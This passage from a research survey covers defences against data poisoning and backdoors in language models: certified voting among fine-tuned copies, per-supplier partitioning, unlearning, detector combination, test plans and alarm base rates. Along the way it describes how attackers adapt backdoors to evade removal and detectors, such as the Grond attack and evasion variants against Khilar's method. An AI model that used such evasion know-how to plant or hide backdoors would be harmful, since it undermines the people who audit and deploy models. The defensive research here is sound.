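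Li and Kim tested each part of the score separately. Ranking channels by the size of the change alone left an attack success rate of 10.3 per cent, about the same as the full score's 10.7, while ranking them by the agreement between backdoors alone left 77 per cent. The agreement term, which was meant to identify what different backdoors have in common, contributed nothing to the removal and only slightly helped to preserve other abilities. The channels that poisoning changes most may simply be important for learning any new behaviour.

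A low attack success rate also doesn't prove that the trigger has lost all influence. According to *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), a common unlearning method can stop the original attack but redirect the trigger to a different wrong class. Two of the tests above measured whether answers to triggered inputs were correct. In the mathematics test, the Llama model solved triggered problems almost as well as ordinary ones. With four defensive triggers, Kim and Lee's Qwen3 1.7B answered 69 to 79 per cent of triggered requests correctly, compared with 76 to 79 per cent of ordinary ones, so the trigger had at most a small remaining effect.

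Removing everything that works like a backdoor can also remove something the owner wants. *BackFlush* (2026) trains a suspect model on auxiliary data and then makes it unlearn that data. With the standard unlearning method, this removed the backdoors but also destroyed the model's watermark, a hidden signature that identifies its owner. Keeping the watermark required a gentler unlearning method.

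Kim and Lee, Bouger and colleagues, and the dummy method's developers did not test an attacker who designs the backdoor to resist removal. The dummy method's developers argue that adapting would be difficult because the defender plants the dummy after the attacker has delivered the model. This keeps the defender's choice of trigger secret, but they acknowledge that an attacker who knows the general method could still try to make the backdoor's activations unlike those of a typical dummy. *Plato's Form* (2026) reports tests against adaptive backdoors. Its method builds a typical pattern of weight changes from pairs of clean and backdoored models, then suppresses whatever matches it in the suspect model. In two language models, it balanced removing backdoors and preserving ability better than six earlier defences, including in the adaptive tests.

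## How far can a threat model guide the design of a general defence?

Several of the defences described so far depend on unstated conditions, such as the learning rate or the share of poisoned data. Designers who want to assume as little as possible have to state their conditions precisely enough for others to check them.

### Six questions

A threat model is precise enough if readers can use it to answer six questions. The table gives the answers for a vote among fine-tuned models and for the runtime game, two defences that come with proofs.

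| Question | Ghitu and Wicker's vote | Christiano and colleagues' game |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker control? | Fine-tuning examples and their labels | The whole function |
| Which quantity has a limit? | The number of examples added or removed | The share of ordinary inputs whose answer changes |
| What does the defender hold? | The data and control of training | The function and random inputs |
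| When does the defender act? | During training and at every answer | When an input arrives |
| When does the defender succeed? | The answer stays the same, or a given harmful answer does not appear | The defender correctly accepts or rejects the input |
| Who moves last? | The attacker, who knows the data, the model's design and the training settings | The attacker, who knows the detection method and chooses the backdoored function after seeing the trigger |

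Ghitu and Wicker write their limit as

|D △ D̃| ≤ r

where D is the clean dataset, D̃ is the poisoned one, and △ selects the examples that are in one but not in the other. By this measure, an altered example counts as two changes, so in their test with software tools the median answer withstands 248 added examples but only 124 altered ones.

How a threat model defines the attacker's success can matter more than the choice of defence. Against nine changes, Ghitu and Wicker's basic vote among 20 copies is guaranteed to keep the first token the same for 10 to 46 per cent of prompts. If the attacker has to produce one particular harmful token, the guarantee covers 26 to 55 per cent. If the same nine changes have to work on a hundred prompts at once, it covers 93 to 99 per cent. These highest figures are the least relevant to a backdoor, because the attacker may need only one prompt to work.

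The attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the model, as Souly and colleagues observe. But the attacker may have read about the defence before choosing those examples. Pichler and colleagues therefore want the attacker to be able to adapt to the defence, rather than the defence to the attacker. Researchers need to show that one defence stops every attack the threat model permits. If they adjust the defence separately for each attack in a benchmark, they show only that each attack tested has some defence that stops it. Defenders may still keep a secret, such as the trigger of a dummy backdoor, if they can replace it whenever it leaks.

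### Why there is no single weakest assumption

One assumption is weaker than another if it permits all the same attacks and some more. For example, assuming that the attacker poisons at most 250 examples is weaker than assuming at most 100. Pichler and colleagues' four types of detector can also be ranked in a single order, because anyone with the information one type needs can also run the types that need less.

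Most assumptions can't be ranked from weaker to stronger like this. Suppose one defence assumes at most 100 poisoned images, with any trigger, and another assumes a trigger of at most 16 pixels, in any number of images. Only the first assumption holds for an attacker who warps 50 whole images, and only the second holds for one who changes a single pixel in each of 10,000 images. Neither assumption is weaker than the other, so there is no single set of minimal assumptions for backdoor defence.

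Defences also can't always be ranked by how much they require of the defender. Khilar's auditor has a trusted base model but no poisoned examples, while someone who filters a dataset has the poisoned examples but perhaps no trusted model.

A designer can check whether a set of assumptions includes any unnecessary ones by relaxing each in turn and seeing whether the guarantee fails. For example, a vote among separately trained models needs a limit on the number of changes to the training data, but it doesn't need to assume that the labels are wrong. When several sets pass this check, the choice between them should depend on which limits the defender can enforce. A company can restrict how many examples each supplier contributes, but not how much of a customer's prompt a trigger takes up.

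### A company fine-tunes a downloaded model

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it to decide whether customers get a refund. It trains the model on a million examples, 5,000 from each of 200 outside suppliers. An attacker could have tampered with the examples or with the downloaded model, and these threats need different defences.

Souly and colleagues note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, and that researchers have studied this risk less than the poisoning of web pages. A company that trains one model on all the data has no guarantee against poisoned examples. It could instead use a hash to divide the examples among 500 copies of the model, about 2,000 each, and decide every refund by a vote among the copies.

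Even a unanimous vote of 500 copies withstands at most 249 added examples, or 0.025 per cent of the data. This maximum depends only on the number of copies, so a larger dataset would not raise it.

To withstand 100 added examples, "refuse the refund" needs at least 351 of the 500 votes. This protection is useful because Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 attack in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make an older language model, T5, treat chosen phrases as negative. Against 250 added examples, there is no guarantee, even if every copy votes the same way.

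More copies would raise the maximum. With 100 examples per copy, as in Ghitu and Wicker's test, the company could train 10,000 copies and withstand up to 4,999 added examples. But at 0.3 seconds per copy, one graphics processor would need 50 minutes for each decision. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that such votes may require thousands of models and thousands of times more data than a single model needs.

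To estimate how many models can vote before accuracy suffers, Wang and Feizi suggest dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples that one model needs. If the dataset has a million examples and a model needs 2,000 to learn the refund policy, the estimate is 500 models. Ghitu and Wicker tried to save time by training only the last three layers of each copy of the model. This made answers about six times faster, but the accuracy of tool choices fell from 67 to 54 per cent, and the median number of changes an attacker would need fell from 249 to 163.

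The vote suits refunds because there are only a few possible decisions. If the company also wants the system to write letters to customers, the copies will disagree about the wording. In Ghitu and Wicker's tests with 20 copies, the basic vote could guarantee an average of about six tokens of an answer against one change and at most half a token against nine. For the letters, the company would have to rely on defences without a proof, such as filters and runtime monitors.

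These numbers don't apply to a backdoor that was already in the downloaded base model, because every copy would inherit it. If the backdoor made every copy approve a refund that the attacker wanted, the certificate would still be correct, but it would only show that nobody could change this answer by adding 249 examples.

Which theoretical results apply depends on how the backdoor got into the base model. Khilar points out that the cryptographic proofs of undetectable backdoors assume an attacker who constructs the weights, which a dishonest publisher could do. If the publisher is honest and somebody poisoned the pretraining data, Kaneko's result on reconstructing the trigger rule may offer more hope. But the company would need known triggered inputs to use it, so the result is mainly a reason to keep records of confirmed attacks. Kaneko notes that blocking each known trigger is not enough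 if the attacker can generate new ones.

Khilar's weight reading has a similar limit. It compares the fine-tuned model with its base, so it can reveal a trigger that the suppliers' data added, but not a backdoor already in the base model, which cancels out in the comparison.

Christiano and colleagues studied runtime detection partly because detecting a backdoor in the model itself can be impossible. They consider runtime detection sufficient when the attacker can modify the model only once, which fits a company that downloads its model once. But their guarantee requires a randomly drawn trigger, and a dishonest publisher would choose the trigger. So the company has no usable guarantee from runtime detection either, and has to depend on a monitor that researchers have tested but not proved to work.

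It could also fine-tune models from three unrelated publishers and follow the majority, which works even if one publisher is dishonest, as long as the other two models agree. This is less effective against poisoned pretraining data, because publishers use much of the same text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27 per cent of DOLMA, a typical pretraining dataset.

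### Limiting the number of corrupted suppliers

An attacker who controls one supplier controls 5,000 examples, 20 times as many as a vote of 500 copies can withstand. The company can avoid this by training a separate copy on each supplier's data. A corrupted supplier then controls only one vote, however many examples it sends. If 150 of the 200 copies refuse a refund and 50 approve it, the decision withstands 49 corrupted suppliers, who together provide 245,000 of the million examples.

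The table shows how many copies an attacker could control under each arrangement. The attacker is certain to fail only if the vote is unanimous and this number is at most 249 of 500 or 99 of 200.

| Attack | Examples divided among 500 copies | One copy for each of 200 suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 added examples from one supplier | 100 | 1 |
| 5,000 poisoned examples from one supplier | 500 | 1 |
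| 100 added examples, one from each of 100 suppliers | 100 | 100 |
| Backdoor in the base model | 500 | 200 |

A defence that counts suppliers therefore doesn't make a weaker assumption than one that counts examples. It handles one thoroughly dishonest supplier much better, but it fails if 100 honest suppliers each copy one poisoned page from the web. It also fails if one attacker can register as 100 suppliers, so the company has to check each supplier's identity. And if only one supplier has some piece of knowledge, that knowledge is lost because the other suppliers outvote it.

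Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, give a theoretical reason to keep suppliers separate. If an attacker can corrupt a fixed share α of pooled examples, older results show that no learning method can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α), even with unlimited data. For α = 10 per cent, that is about 11 per cent. But if the attacker corrupts a fixed share of the suppliers, and this share is below one half, a learner can get as close as it likes to the best possible error. The extra error is at most

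2·s(all honest data) + 6α·s(one supplier's data)

where s is a bound on the gap between the error measured on a sample and the true error. Since s typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, four times as much data from each supplier would roughly halve the extra error. Adding more suppliers need not help, because the second term depends on what each one provides. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that merging all the data and then applying a robust method cannot achieve this result.

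The theorem assumes that all honest suppliers draw examples from the same distribution, which real suppliers seldom do. More seriously, the theorem limits only the average error on ordinary inputs, which a backdoor hardly affects, so a model can meet this limit and still contain a backdoor. The vote instead protects individual answers, including answers to prompts with a trigger.

Companies can also keep suppliers separate without training separate models, by combining the changes that each supplier's data would make to one shared model. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) explains that security then depends on the fraction of dishonest suppliers and not on how much poisoned data they send. But it also estimates, for much simpler models, that the poison can win once the number of parameters exceeds roughly

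N·H²/P²

where N is the number of examples per supplier, H the number of honest suppliers and P the number of dishonest ones. For 5,000 examples each and one dishonest supplier among 200, this is about 200 million parameters, fewer than most language models have. The estimate leaves out constants and may not carry over to language models, but it is a reason not to treat a shared model as equivalent to a vote.

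### Combining defences

The company's vote protects against small amounts of poisoned data, but the company needs something else for larger amounts and for the base model. Abad and colleagues recommend combining general defences with ones made for the particular application. Combining defences helps less if they fail in the same cases.

Suppose two detectors each miss 10 per cent of backdoors. Together they miss 1 per cent if their failures are unrelated, but still 10 per cent if they fail on the same backdoors. Two monitors that both read a model's activations are likely to be closer to the second case. An activation monitor and a check on the model's output text have less in common.

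Attackers can also look for backdoors that several kinds of detector miss. Abad and colleagues distinguish attacks that are hard to see in the input, in the network's representations or in its weights. Warping an image slightly hides the trigger from people but not from a detector that examines representations, while a known adaptive attack evades that detector but has a trigger people can see. The Grond attack is hard to detect in all three places. Combining detectors that cover different places is sensible, but multiplying their failure rates can underestimate the chance that a backdoor evades them all, because attackers don't choose their attacks at random.

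Defences can also interfere with one another. If the company filters all million examples before dividing them, one poisoned example might change which clean examples the filter removes. That could affect many copies at once, which would invalidate the proof behind the vote. Filtering each part separately avoids the problem, because each copy still depends only on its own part.

Some protections need no assumptions about the backdoor. If a person has to approve every refund above £200, a trigger can't cause a larger one without that person's consent. This limits the damage without finding or removing the backdoor.

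### A test plan

A proof covers every attack its threat model permits. The company has to test its other defences, and the threat model can determine which attacks to try. The tests should vary the trigger, for example from a fixed phrase to a writing style to a subject that customers mention. They should vary the number of poisoned examples separately, since a defence may depend on either. Tests with 50, 250, 1,000 and 5,000 poisoned examples would extend well beyond the limit of the vote's guarantee, where the company depends on the other defences. Some tests should concentrate the poison in one supplier's data, and others should spread it across several suppliers.

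Abad and colleagues advise choosing varied test attacks rather than many, and including easy ones. They found that only 9 of 183 papers measured how well the test attacks were hidden.

Khilar's study is a useful example of how to keep testing separate from development. Khilar developed the method on 23 trigger designs, wrote down its rules, and then tested it on eight new designs that shared no words with the old ones. However, Khilar acknowledges that four of the eight influenced a later rule about which layers to read, so those four were not new for that rule.

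Repeated runs also provide less evidence than they seem to. In four tests with different attackers, Khilar's method missed the same two models, both of which used the same trigger phrase. Khilar counts this as one result. A test plan should therefore include many trigger designs, not just many training runs of a few.

The testers should include people who know exactly how the defence works and try to defeat it, and the company should record what they had to sacrifice to succeed. Khilar tried two variants of one evasion. Both defeated the method completely, but one destroyed the backdoor in half of the models and the other did not harm it. Someone who had tested only the destructive variant might have concluded that attackers can't evade the method without risking the backdoor.

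The plan also needs clean models, which researchers often leave out. These should be varied, because false alarms were sometimes related to how much a clean model had trained on adversarial examples, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. The number of clean models also matters. After Khilar rescaled the weights, the method flagged none of six clean models, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 39 per cent would do the same one time in 20. To rule out a rate above 5 per cent with the same confidence, a tester needs to see no false alarms on 59 clean models.

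### What an alarm means

Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 models contain a backdoor, and a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. It flags 90 of the 100 backdoored models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, about 15 per cent, really have a backdoor. In general, the share is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

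The same detector looks much better on a benchmark in which half the models have backdoors, because about 95 per cent of its alarms are then correct. Pichler and colleagues' measure of risk also assumes this even split, and by that measure the detector is wrong only 7.5 per cent of the time.

Nobody knows what share of models are backdoored. If it were 0.1 per cent, fewer than 2 per cent of alarms would be correct. If it were 1 per cent, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9 per cent for half the alarms to be correct. Reducing false alarms therefore helps far more than catching the last 10 per cent of backdoors.

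A detector like this can still help decide which models to examine further. A second test with the same error rates would leave 81 backdoored models and about 25 clean ones, so 77 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but clean models with natural backdoors might set off both.

### Can anyone put limits on attacks against language models?

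Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, doubt that formal threat models are much help with language models. Of the six areas of attack research they compare, only poisoning and backdoor research has all seven of the difficulties they list.

Rando and colleagues start with image classifiers, where researchers could limit how much an attacker changes each pixel and count the wrong answers. This problem was simpler than real security, but a system that failed it could not be secure. With language models, almost any text could be part of an attack, and a "harmful" answer has no formal definition. Poison can enter during pretraining or later, and one stage of training can overwrite the effects of another. Training a large model can cost millions of dollars, so researchers can't easily train a clean version for comparison. Rando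 and colleagues conclude that defences have "little hope" of being based on firm principles.

A limit on the number of poisoned examples avoids part of this objection, because it applies whatever the prompt contains. Ghitu and Wicker's later results for software tools are a counterexample to Rando and colleagues' pessimism when success has an exact definition, as it does for refunds. For longer text, Ghitu and Wicker's guarantees are so short that the pessimism still seems right.

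Even counting examples is hard because, as Rando and colleagues point out, the data for language models are full of near-copies, with no clear boundary between one item and the next. Exact copies of a poisoned example have the same hash, so they all go to the same copy of the model and affect only one vote. Near-copies can go to different copies of the model, and each counts as a separate change.

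Rando and colleagues also discuss the view that several imperfect defences together may be good enough. They accept that such systems protect users, but warn that complicated or secret systems are difficult for outsiders to test. Publishing the threat model and the test results would only partly reduce this drawback of combining defences.

Automated judges can also make test results misleading. Researchers often use a language model to decide whether an answer is harmful. If the defence uses a similar model to block harmful answers, it will look almost perfect, because it blocks the same answers the judge would have counted as harmful. The company should use a different judge or, for decisions such as refunds, check the action directly.

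Despite their pessimism, Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers who want scientific understanding should still study narrow problems with exact definitions, while those who study real risks can demonstrate attacks without such definitions. They admit that narrow problems can be hard too, since the one about small pixel changes remained unsolved after a decade.

The formal part is useful to the company even though it covers little of the system. The company can learn from it how many votes a refund decision needs to withstand 100 poisoned examples, and that no amount of care with the suppliers will protect against the publisher of the base model.
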